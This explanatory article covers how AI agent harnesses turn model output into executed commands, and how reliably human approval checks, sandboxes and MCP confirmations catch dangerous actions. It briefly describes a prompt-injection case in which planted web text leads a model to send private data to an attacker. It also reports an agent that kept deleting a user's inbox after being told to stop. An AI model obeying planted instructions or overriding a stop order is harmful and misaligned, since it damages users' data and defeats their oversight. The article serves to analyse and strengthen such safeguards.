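# How AI model text is connected to execution, and how often a human check survives

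## What does it mean to connect a model's text to execution?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on huge collections of writing and computer code, so the output may be a letter to a landlord or a working command for erasing a disk. The command does nothing until a person types it into a computer or another program passes it to one. Anthropic tells developers who build on its Claude models, in *How tool use works*, that "the model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI made the same point in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), when it first linked its chatbot to outside services: its models can only "emit text" unaided, and "another process" has to follow any instructions in that text.

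In an ordinary chatbot, that other process is a person. Commercial software now often uses a program instead, which may or may not pause for a person's approval before acting.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a user is short of disk space and types "delete the old log files". (Logs are the running records that programs keep, and they pile up.)

In a chat window, the model's reply might contain the line `find logs -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`. On a Mac or Linux machine, this command deletes files in the logs folder that end in .log and have not changed for more than 30 days. The user never said how old the files had to be, so the 30 came from the model. The command runs only if the user copies it, pastes it into a terminal (the window in which a computer accepts typed commands) and presses Enter. Until then, the user can change 30 to 90, ask what `-delete` does, or decide not to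 run it, though nothing forces the user to read the command first.

Now the user types the same words into a coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A harness sits between the user and the model. This program builds the model's input, reads its output and carries out the actions specified there. The harness sends the model the user's request along with a list of available functions, one of which runs terminal commands. The model returns a tool call, which is output in an agreed format that the harness reads as a request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, the function is the one that runs terminal commands, and the argument is the same `find` line as before. The harness runs it, adds whatever the computer printed to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The next output may be another tool call, perhaps to check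 how much space the deletion freed. This repeats until the model produces output with no tool call, and the harness shows that text to the user.

A model and a harness working in this loop make up an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), that includes what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run must stop. So when people say "Claude deleted the files", it was the harness that deleted them, acting on text from Claude. The model's output was nearly the same on both routes.

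Before running a tool call, the harness can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action, here the `find` command. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks an action can reach. A sandbox that covers only the user's project folder would let the command clear out `logs` but block a command aimed at the operating system's own records. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the settings guide for Claude Code, distinguishes permission modes, which control whether the user is asked, from sandboxes, which limit what an action can reach once it runs.

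A harness can have both of these or neither. Mini-SWE-agent, at the small end of the sample studied by Barbaste and colleagues, is roughly 100 lines of code that give a model a terminal. Its safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex, at the other end, combines written rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox built on the operating system.

### Four kinds of connection

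Products and home-made programs connect text to execution in four main ways, which overlap.

The most general way to connect a model's text to execution is the tool call. A developer writes some functions, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund, and the harness runs whichever function the model's output names. A few tools, such as web search, run on the AI company's own servers, which usually report what ran to the developer's program only afterwards.

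A code interpreter is a feature that runs code written by the model and returns the result to the model. For example, when a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model may write a short program that the interpreter runs to produce the chart.

Coding assistants with auto-approve edit files and run commands, often on the user's own machine. Auto-approve means any setting that lets actions run without a person approving each one. One example is an allow rule, which lets every action matching a stored pattern run without a prompt. Another is a bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission prompts and doesn't replace them with any other review.

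The fourth way is to write a short script, with no product involved, that sends a question to a model and passes the answer to a shell, the program that interprets terminal commands. Anthropic discourages a similar practice, telling developers that if they are writing a search pattern to extract a decision from free text, the decision should have been a tool call. Developers also run complete agents from scripts or servers with no user present to answer the agent's questions, which is called headless mode. The harness then needs a policy for handling those questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code by default block any call that needs approval during a headless run, unless the developer has arranged the approval beforehand.

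### From Wikipedia lookups to coding agents, 2022 to 2026

The loop behind most current agents goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022), which prompted a Google model to alternate between a "thought", an action and an observation. For question answering, the actions were short strings such as `search[entity]`. A program recognised the string, queried Wikipedia and added the first five sentences of the page to the model's input. Compared with reasoning alone, the loop raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9% on a fact-checking test but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% on a test of multi-step questions.

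Four months later, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to place such calls in its own text. The researchers had the model propose calls at many points in ordinary documents, ran them all, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the documents with those calls inserted. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 trial participants, for example, the trained model would write a calculator call to divide 400 by 1,400. When the model wrote a special marker, the surrounding program paused it, ran the calculator, inserted 0.29 and let the model continue. The other tools were a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. Like the Wikipedia actions in *ReAct*, none of these tools could change anything outside the conversation.

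That restriction did not last long. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to companies such as Instacart and Expedia and could take actions at a user's request. The same day, it announced a code interpreter, which ran code in a sandbox with no internet access to keep the code from having "unintended side-effects in the real world".

Auto-GPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's models to break a user's goal into steps and carry them out, came out a week later. By default, it prompted the user for approval before acting. Typing `y` authorised one command, and `y -N` authorised the next N commands. Auto-GPT's *Usage* page also listed a "continuous mode", available almost as soon as the prompts themselves, that ran without them. The developers marked this mode as not recommended because the program might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

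OpenAI made it routine to connect a model's text to execution in June 2023. Its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced models trained to output function calls in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, so developers no longer had to struggle to get a usable format from free text. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned about what people now call prompt injection, where someone plants text in material an agent reads in order to redirect what the agent does. It advised developers to add "user confirmation steps" before an application sends an email, posts online or buys something. In OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, the model still outputs the call and the developer's code still takes the action.

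By 2026 coding agents were common tools. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). In March 2026 Claude Code still asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users who tired of approving actions could set up a sandbox or start the program in bypass mode, using a flag with "dangerously" in its name. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another option, a reviewer model, which is a second model or a second call to a model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user. OpenAI followed in April with a reviewer for Codex, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

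New sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the reviewer model switched on since 14 August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The settings guide now lists this as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Unless users change a setting, a model decides whether the `find` command runs in these sessions.

### What a human check needs

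A human check is a point at which a person sees an action before it takes effect and can refuse it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that the makers of current agents leave most of the oversight work to users without giving them the means to do it.

The person has to see the action in time to stop it. The `find` command does not move the files it deletes to a trash folder, so a message that arrives after it has run is too late to save them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking after an irreversible step "notification rather than control". Inspecting the finished work cannot replace a check beforehand, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code that the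 developer later reviews.

The person also has to understand what they are looking at. A user who cannot read `-mtime +30` can see the whole command without knowing which files it will delete. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this understanding epistemic access, and they require only that the person know enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it. Even that takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that users of agents are trying to get their own work done while they supervise, and that the actions arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

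Finally, the person must be able to refuse, and must do so when the action is dangerous. Sterz and colleagues divide this into three requirements. The overseer needs causal power, which a disconnected stop button does not provide. They need self-control, which includes staying attentive; the paper's example is someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent the harm. A developer with a deadline can click "refuse" but has a constant incentive not to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which studies catastrophic risk, gives much the same list and concludes that approval becomes "largely formal" where these conditions are missing.

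None of this requires a person to see every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take longer chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on which points are chosen, because no person checks a dangerous action that falls between them.

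### The two factors

One line of arithmetic holds these conditions together:

**share of dangerous actions stopped = share shown to a person × share of those refused**

An action is "dangerous" if it would do serious or hard-to-reverse harm that the user did not ask for, and "shown" if it is shown to a person before it takes effect. The second factor depends on the person's understanding, attention and willingness. The product is exact because the second factor counts only actions that a person saw.

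In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, the harness shows 40 of them to the user, and the user refuses 10 of those 40. The human check stops 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%, of the dangerous actions. Even a perfectly attentive user would stop only 40%. In bypass mode, the share shown to the user is close to zero, so the user's skill hardly matters. In the chat window, the share is one because the user has to paste every command, so the check depends entirely on whether the user reads the commands.

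More prompts raise the first factor, but Anthropic and others report that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention, which lowers the second. Asking more often can therefore make people less safe. If the harness in the example showed all 100 actions among thousands of harmless ones, and the user's refusal rate fell to 5%, the check would stop 5 actions instead of 10.

Evidence about the first factor comes from settings and usage logs, which show the mode sessions start in, the allow rules users have stored, and how many actions would have triggered a prompt. AI companies hold most of these records. The logs cover all actions, but the formula concerns only dangerous ones. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues show 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 (7.2%) would have interrupted a user in manual mode. The snapshot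 doesn't show what share of the dangerous actions a person would have seen. That share would be much higher than 7.2% if OpenAI set the sandbox's boundaries well, because most of the dangerous actions would then be among the 720.

Logs are even weaker evidence for the second factor. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose that 3 in every 100 of those prompts concern something dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused exactly those three would have a 97% approval rate, but so would a careless one who refused three harmless actions and approved the dangerous ones. Telling them apart requires someone who knows in advance which action is dangerous. In practice, an experimenter swaps a dangerous command into a prompt, records the reviewer's answer and makes sure that nothing harmful runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls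 for tests of this kind, together with approval times and rejection rates, as evidence for any claim that a human approves an agent's actions. By its reasoning, an agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy states when approval is a formality.

Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2026 with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. People may behave differently with their own files at stake. A planted test also cannot measure the first factor, because the experimenter shows every participant the dangerous command, whereas a harness in ordinary use may run it without showing it to anyone.

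## How does a program turn model text into a tool call?

The earlier request to delete old log files shows how a harness turns text into action, because every stage leaves text we can read.

### The log files, stage by stage

The harness starts with a description of each function that the model may request. For a function that runs terminal commands, the description could look like this:

```json
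{
  "name": "run_command",
  "description": "Run a command in the user's terminal and return its output.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": {"type": "string"},
      "timeout_seconds": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 600}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

The last part is an argument schema, which lists the function's arguments and the type of value each one needs. Here `command` is required and must be text, while `timeout_seconds` is optional and must be a whole number from 1 to 600. The harness puts this description into the model's input along with the user's request, "delete the old log files". The model works from the description and never sees the function's code. Some harnesses supply many descriptions. Of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Mini-SWE-agent has one tool, Claude Code has 43, and OpenClaw,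 an assistant that people reach through messaging apps, has more than 100.

The model's output might begin with a sentence for the user, such as "I'll delete logs that haven't changed in 30 days." It then contains a marker that opens a tool call, the line below, and a marker that closes the call.

```json
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "find logs -name \"*.log\" -mtime +30 -delete"}}
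```

In JSON, a quotation mark shows where a piece of text ends, so a quotation mark inside the command needs a backslash before it to show that the text continues. If the model leaves out a backslash, the whole line is invalid JSON.

The parser, the part of the harness that looks for calls, finds the two markers and converts the text between them into a name and a set of arguments. The harness then validates the call by checking that it has a function called `run_command`, that `command` is present, and that its value is text. It then looks the name up in a table of functions and runs the matching one, which deletes the files.

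When a deletion succeeds, `find` prints nothing. The harness therefore adds something like this to the conversation:

```json
{"exit_code": 0, "output": ""}
```

An exit code of 0 usually means that a command finished without an error. The result contains no list or count of the deleted files, so any number in the model's closing message would be a guess. The harness then sends the longer conversation back to the model for the next round.

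### The loop, and the line where a person fits

In outline, the harness does this:

```
conversation = tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    output = model(conversation)
    add output to conversation
    calls = parse(output)
    if calls is empty:
        show output to the user
        stop
    for each call in calls:
        if call does not fit its schema:
            result = description of the error
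        else if must_ask(call) and user_refuses(call):   # <-- PERMISSION PROMPT (optional)
            result = "The user refused this call."
        else:
            result = functions[call.name](call.arguments)
        add result to conversation
```

The inner loop is there because one reply can contain several calls. OpenHands, an open-source harness, can run all the calls in a reply as a batch. Claude Code runs calls at the same time if they only read files, and one at a time if they change something.

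The permission prompt belongs on the marked line, after the harness has identified the call and before it runs anything. `must_ask` stands for whatever rules decide whether the prompt appears. If a developer deletes that branch, the program still works, and the model produces the same `find` command because its input so far contains nothing about the branch. If the user refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as more text, and its next output may be a question, an apology or a different command that does the same job.

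*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, who helped create Mini-SWE-agent, shows how to build a complete agent in about 60 lines of Python. The program prints each command on the screen and immediately runs it, so a person watching sees the command but has no real chance to refuse it. In a note on the line that runs commands, they warn readers to be careful with untrusted input, and the input to that line is whatever the model wrote.

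That design is reasonable for a research tool whose commands run in a disposable environment. Mini-SWE-agent can run its commands in a container, a sealed-off space on the same machine, and Lieret and colleagues describe the change as little more than swapping one execution call for another. But the container is optional, and the tutorial's code runs commands directly on the reader's computer.

### Searching for a pattern

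The oldest way to read a model's output is to tell the model in ordinary language how to write an action, then search its reply for text in that format. ReAct used this method in 2022 with `search[entity]` strings. The open-source KodeAgent contains code that looks for "Thought:", "Action:" and "Args:" in a reply, a layout close to ReAct's.

Lieret and colleagues have the model write its command between two rows of three backticks, with the label `bash-action` at the top. (Bash is a common shell.) A regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, then captures everything between the label and the next row of backticks.

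This only guarantees that some text in the reply had the right format. The model can still write no block, two blocks, or one with the wrong label, so the programmer has to decide how the parser handles those cases. The tutorial's first parser takes the first block if there are several. If there are none, it returns an empty command, which the agent runs. A later version accepts only replies with exactly one block and otherwise sends the model a reminder of the format.

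*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reproduces the instructions that version 1 of Mini-SWE-agent gave its model. They require exactly one block containing one command, but allow several commands to be joined by `&&` (run the next if this one succeeds) or `||` (run the next if this one fails). A single block can therefore contain a long chain of commands, and a person who approved the block would approve the whole chain.

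The method works despite its looseness. Lieret and colleagues report that this design scores up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software bugs. They also say readers should not expect worse performance if they skip the tool-call features that AI companies provide.

### Special tokens and JSON

A fenced block consists of characters that also appear in ordinary writing. AI companies can avoid this overlap because models read and write tokens, which are numbered chunks of text, often a few characters long. A developer can add tokens that stand for no ordinary text and train the model to produce one before a call and another after it. Toolformer used a forerunner of these tokens, a marker at which the surrounding program paused the model. The function-calling models that OpenAI released in June 2023 made trained JSON calls a standard feature for developers.

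Such tokens let the harness distinguish tool calls from other text much more clearly. A model can show a user the full command for deleting log files, and the parser will ignore it as long as the opening token is absent. This holds only if the software also encodes users' messages and web pages as ordinary characters, so that nobody can type the special token into them.

Training makes valid JSON likely between the delimiting tokens, but the model still picks each token by probability, so it can drop a bracket or invent an argument. People make similar mistakes. *How to Write an Agent* (evilsocket, 2025) includes a sample call with a comma after its last argument, which a strict JSON parser would reject.

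### Decoding within a schema

Constrained decoding removes the uncertainty about format by changing how the software picks tokens. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Normally the software picks from all of them. Under constrained decoding, it first works out which tokens could still lead to output that fits the schema, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

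**p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (the sum of p(u) over every token u in A)**

for a token in A, and 0 for any other.

Suppose the model has just written `"timeout_seconds":` and gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark (which could begin "ten minutes"), 0.3 to the digit 6 and 0.1 to the digit 3. The schema requires a whole number, so the software rules out the quotation mark, even though it was the most likely continuation. The digit 6 now has a probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75, and the digit 3 has 0.25.

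The guarantee covers only finished output, so a call may be incomplete if the model hits its length limit. Decoders also differ in which schema rules they can enforce, so a well-designed harness validates the arguments again when it receives them. If the developer sets the decoder to make every reply a call, the model can't output a question about which log files the user meant.

A schema ensures that arguments are well formed, which is a very weak assurance for a tool like `run_command`, because any text is a valid value for `command`. The `find` command passes validation with 30 days or with 3, and even if the model aims it at the whole disk. A developer could replace `run_command` with a narrower function called `delete_logs`, whose only argument is `older_than_days` with a minimum of 90. The harness would then reject the 30-day deletion before any file was lost. The schema still could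 not determine whether this user wanted any logs deleted today, because it covers only the arguments and not what the user asked for.

### When the parser gets it wrong

The most obvious failure is a reply that the parser can't read. The script in Nader's *You Could've Invented Claude Code* handles this in the simplest way, by printing the reply and stopping. Lieret and colleagues send the model an error message with an example of the right format, then run the loop again. KodeAgent allows three parsing attempts. Mini-SWE-agent used to retry until it reached one of its other limits, but Barbaste and colleagues found that it now stops after a set number of malformed replies in a row. These caps are evidence that developers met the problem often enough to write code for it, but they don't show how often it happens.

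A retry makes the model generate new text, so the second attempt may fix the format but also change the command, for example by replacing 30 with 60.

Some harnesses detect a related fault, in which the model repeats valid calls. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical calls. Hermes, an open-source harness, warns the model after two identical failures and can halt after eight, but the halt is off by default. OpenCode, another open-source harness, opens a permission prompt after three identical calls in a row. This is a human check, but only repetition triggers it, so a single destructive command would not.

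If the parser can't read a reply, nothing runs, so the failure is fairly harmless. Extracting the wrong text is worse. callmephilip (2025) reported on GitHub that Mini-SWE-agent misread commands with a fenced block inside them, such as a command that writes a documentation page containing sample commands. A pattern that stops at the first closing fence mistakes the end of the sample for the end of the command, and the harness may run only the first part. A maintainer replied that the parser was correct, since the model knew the rule and could make such edits in two steps. The maintainer still suggested replacing the fence with an unusual tag. By November 2025 the project offered this as a setting, which the maintainer expected to solve the problem in almost all cases.

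Length limits can do similar damage to JSON. Some parsers repair incomplete JSON by closing any open quotation marks and brackets. If the model was writing `rm -r logs/old`, which deletes one subfolder, and the output broke off after `logs`, the repaired call would delete the whole folder. It would pass validation because `rm -r logs` is valid text. Pi, a deliberately small harness, guards against this by refusing to run any of the calls in a reply that reaches the length limit, including those that look complete. A permission prompt is a weaker defence because it would show the user the shortened command with no sign that anything was missing.

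The reverse mistake also happens, when a tool call written by the model is shown to the user as text. In *Code edit tool error*, a May 2025 thread on the forum of the coding editor Cursor, a user posted a reply in which a whole edit to a program had appeared as plain text, with the special closing markers visible at the end.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, lets a harness use functions from other people's programs in addition to its own. A company that hosts databases, for example, can write one MCP server and make its functions available to any assistant that supports the standard.

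The protocol divides the work between a host, which is the application the user runs, a client, which is the connector inside it, and a server, which offers the tools. They exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a named function. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name, description and argument schema of each tool, and the harness can place these in the model's input just as it did with `run_command`. When the model's output names one of the tools, the client sends a `tools/call` request. Without its identification and version fields, it might look like this:

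```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_logs", "arguments": {"older_than_days": 90}}}
```

The server runs the function and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. The function may therefore run on someone else's machine.

The protocol also separates two kinds of failure. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model is unlikely to fix. If the tool itself fails, for example because a departure date is in the past, it returns an ordinary result marked as an error. Clients are supposed to show that result to the model so that it can correct the call and retry.

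MCP is now very widespread. Barbaste and colleagues found it in eight of the eleven harnesses they examined. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits. This self-reported figure doesn't show how many users MCP has, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

### Is the wording on human approval binding?

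The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. Applications should also present confirmation prompts and make clear which tools the model can use. For sensitive operations, *Tools* advises showing the user the arguments before the call is sent, in case it would leak private data.

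The MCP specification takes its capitalized key words from BCP 14, which defines them for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. A harness that never shows a confirmation prompt can therefore comply with MCP. The specification also states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

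The drafters used MUST for other requirements on the page. Servers must validate all tool inputs and limit how often clients can call them. Clients must treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. A client that connects over the web must reject a tool if certain labels in its definition contain a line break. But a client can run a deletion without asking anyone and still comply with the protocol.

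The general overview in the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the November 2025 version, sounds stricter: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But the document gives its key words their binding sense only when they appear in capitals, so this lower-case "must" does not make consent compulsory, although a developer reading it in the ordinary way would think it did. The document also says that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. A later draft of the overview keeps both statements. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers changes from the November version to the July one, lists nine major and twelve minor changes, none of which affects the wording on approval.

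A `tools/call` request contains a tool's name and arguments but has no standard field to record whether a person approved the call, so the server receives the same message either way.

The July version gives servers a better way to ask the user a question. A server can now answer a call with a request for more input, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to confirm a query that would delete data. This lets the company that holds the data add its own check, which is better than relying entirely on the harness. But the answer still arrives as a field that reads "accept", and the server has to trust that the client asked a person.

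Another option is to place a program between the model and the server. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy that receives each `tools/call` request before the server does and then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user. Because the proxy controls whether the call goes through, it works regardless of what the model writes. Its weakness is that it relies on the server's own descriptions of what each tool does. Yan had a model sort tools by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money. On 100 previously unseen tools, it matched human labellers on the main action 90% of the time and on the exact set of actions 69% of the time. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on everyday ones may well be higher. But when a tool is mislabelled, the proxy can fail to apply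 the user's rule for it.

### Instructions to the model are not a check

Telling the model to ask first does not make the program wait for approval. Yan recounts how a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after the researcher told it to stop. The instruction was in the model's input, where it could make some outputs more likely than others, but the loop had no branch that waited for an answer.

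A program can describe a safeguard to its model without implementing it. OpenCode gives its model a warning that the file-editing tool will return an error if the model has not read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found nothing in the tool's source code that tracks which files the model has read. The warning may still improve the model's behaviour, but an edit to an unread file would go through.

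Prompt instructions are also easy to change. In April 2026, the prompt for Mistral Vibe, a coding harness from the French company Mistral, forbade the model to commit code (save changes to a project's permanent history). By July, the developers had replaced the rule with instructions on how to commit.

A branch in the harness is more reliable than an instruction, but it also depends on the person who sets it up. Willison, a programmer and blogger, had an AI model write a small coding agent that can edit files and run commands. Its usage instructions list two ways to start it: with `--yolo`, short for "you only live once", or with `--allow "pytest*"`, which allows a group of testing commands. The user chooses in the terminal, before the model produces any text.

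## What happens when a model's code runs directly, in a code interpreter or a script?

The `run_command` tool in the log-file example accepts one line at a time. A code interpreter accepts a whole program, and a home-made script may run whatever the model replies, without a tool call. Both are easy to build and give a person fewer chances to step in.

### Write, run, read the error, rewrite

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks for monthly totals. The column names aren't in the conversation, so the model writes a program that tries to add up a column with a guessed name, `Revenue`. The interpreter runs it, and Python stops with the message `KeyError: 'Revenue'` because the spreadsheet has no such column. The harness adds the message to the conversation. The model then writes a second program that prints the column names, one of which is `revenue_eur`, and a third that uses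 the right name and produces the totals. A user who doesn't open the details sees only the finished table.

*PyBench* (2024), a test of models on practical Python tasks, uses the same cycle. The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches the step limit, which is ten by default.

Error messages let the model correct its code and run it again. Programmers wrote these messages for other programmers, and a model trained on huge amounts of code can use them unchanged. But running a corrected program does not undo what the earlier one did. If a program renames 200 files and crashes on the 201st, those 200 keep their new names, and the corrected version starts in a folder that no longer matches the one the code was written for.

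### One tool in place of many

In the previous section's design, a developer writes a separate function for each kind of action. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing them all with one tool that runs Python, an approach it calls CodeAct. Models are trained on far more Python than on any developer's private JSON format. Python also has ready-made packages for jobs such as reading spreadsheets, so developers don't have to write a tool for each one. A program can also store results, repeat a step for every item in a list and act only when a condition holds, so a single action can replace many calls.

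For the log files, the model could write this:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import time

cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 24 * 60 * 60
for log in Path("logs").rglob("*.log"):
    if log.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
        print(log)
```

The program lists every log file that has not changed for 30 days. If the model instead had one tool for listing a folder and another for looking up a file's date, the same job would take 401 calls for 400 log files.

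Wang and colleagues compared code, JSON and plain text as formats for calling tools, using 17 models. On tasks that needed only one call, where loops and variables could not help, code matched or beat the other formats for most models. They then wrote 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, and gave each model up to ten rounds per task. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed an average of 5.5 rounds with code, 7.7 with plain text and 7.6 with JSON. Weak models gained little. No open-source model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and the best open-source model did slightly better with JSON than with code.

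All 17 models are long out of date, but current products use the same idea. Barbaste and colleagues found that the model in Codex can write its tool calls as JavaScript, which the harness then executes.

When a model acts through code, its supervisor has up to 30% fewer actions to approve, but each approval covers more. If the model writes `log.unlink()` where the program above has `print(log)`, the program deletes the files instead of listing them, and a user who approves it once has approved 400 deletions. The harness receives a call to the same Python tool either way, so a rule based only on the tool's name treats both programs the same.

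A general code tool can also make a narrower control pointless. A developer may set the harness to ask before every call to a `delete_file` function, but Python code can delete files without calling it. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 popular open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* and found that 152 offered overlapping routes to the same kind of power. A control on one route may not cover the others. Dai and colleagues flagged these overlaps for review but did not confirm a flaw in each.

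### Hosted and local interpreters

OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in March 2023 and released it to ChatGPT's paying subscribers that July. It ran programs on OpenAI's servers without requiring the user's approval. Approval was hardly necessary, because the sandbox had no internet access and held only copies of the files the user had uploaded. A bad program could ruin those copies and waste some computing time.

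Open Interpreter, an open-source program released later that year, moved the same cycle to the user's own computer. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it as running Python, JavaScript and shell code locally. Running locally gave the model's code access to the user's files and internet connection, so Open Interpreter displayed each piece of code and asked before running it. Users could turn off this confirmation with a `-y` flag or the `auto_run` setting.

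The difference between hosted and local tools has mostly lasted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer developers hosted interpreters, which usually run the model's code without asking for approval. On users' own machines, coding assistants now do much of what Open Interpreter did, since a model with a terminal can write a program to a file and run it.

Local tools vary widely in how well they confine that code. Barbaste and colleagues describe the sandbox in Codex, which on Linux lets commands read the disk but write only to chosen folders, and blocks network access. The Mac and Windows versions rely on restrictions built into those systems. Gemini CLI has its own sandbox, and Claude Code offers an optional one. OpenCode and Hermes have no sandbox at the operating-system level. For Hermes, isolation depends on which of six environments the user chooses for running commands.

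The developers of Pi deliberately leave out a sandbox because, they argue, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." That concern is reasonable, but even users who understand the risk have no protection unless they install an extension that provides it. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests for models, instead recommends that developers first sandbox systems with attached interpreters, then treat a model's refusal to run malicious code as an extra layer of protection.

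### What a sandbox leaves open

A coding assistant needs permission to write in the user's own project, so a program can do a lot of harm without exceeding the sandbox's limits, as with the `find` command. A sandbox also doesn't stop a program from calculating the wrong totals.

Network access adds back much of what the sandbox removed. A program needs it to download a missing package, but the same connection can carry the user's files to someone else. In its 2025 security guidance, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives the example of a tool that summarises websites. Text planted on a page instructs the model to collect private material from the conversation, and the tool sends it to an attacker's server. (OWASP is a nonprofit whose lists of common security risks many software developers follow.)

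Connected accounts matter even more, because their effects happen on other computers. Suppose an interpreter can write to only one temporary folder but also has a key to the user's email. The model's code can then delete every message in the mailbox without breaking the sandbox's file rules. Running such an interpreter on a provider's servers doesn't make it safe.

Hermes skips its own check for dangerous commands when commands run in a container. The check comes back if the user shares a folder from the real machine with the container. This makes sense for files, but an email key inside the container would need its own safeguard.

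### Piping a reply into a shell

A script can connect a model to a computer in one line:

```bash
claude -p "Reply with only a shell command that prints today's date" | sh
```

In the command `claude -p "question" | sh`, `claude -p` starts Claude Code in headless mode, sends the model one question and prints the reply. The pipe (`|`) passes that reply to `sh`, a shell, which runs it as though someone had typed it. If the model replies `date`, the computer prints the date.

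This script has no parser or schema, so it works only if the model replies with a command and nothing else. If the reply opens with "Here is the command:", the shell looks for a program called `Here`, prints an error and moves on to the next line. If it opens with "Here's the command:", the apostrophe starts a quotation that never ends, and nothing runs. Those failures are harmless, but if a reply warns against a command and prints it on its own line, the shell may run that line too.

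Claude Code's permission settings make no difference here, because they apply only to the tool calls that Claude Code carries out. The piped text leaves Claude Code as an ordinary answer, and a separate program runs it, so even the strictest mode adds no check on that last step.

Adding one takes two more lines:

```bash
claude -p "Reply with only a shell command that prints today's date" > reply.sh
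cat reply.sh
read -p "Run this? (y/n) " ok && [ "$ok" = y ] && sh reply.sh
```

This version saves the reply, displays it and runs it only if the user types `y`. Someone has to be at the keyboard, but many people write scripts so that they don't have to be there.

### eval, exec and generated SQL

Programming languages have built-in ways to run text as code. In Python, `eval` calculates the value of an expression and `exec` runs a whole program. A script might ask a model to turn "400 out of 1,400" into an expression, then pass the reply, `400 / 1400`, to `eval`, which returns about 0.29. The programmer needed only arithmetic, but `eval` accepts any Python expression, including one that reads a file or starts another program, so the script in effect contains a code interpreter without a sandbox. A function that accepted only numbers and arithmetic signs would return the same answers.

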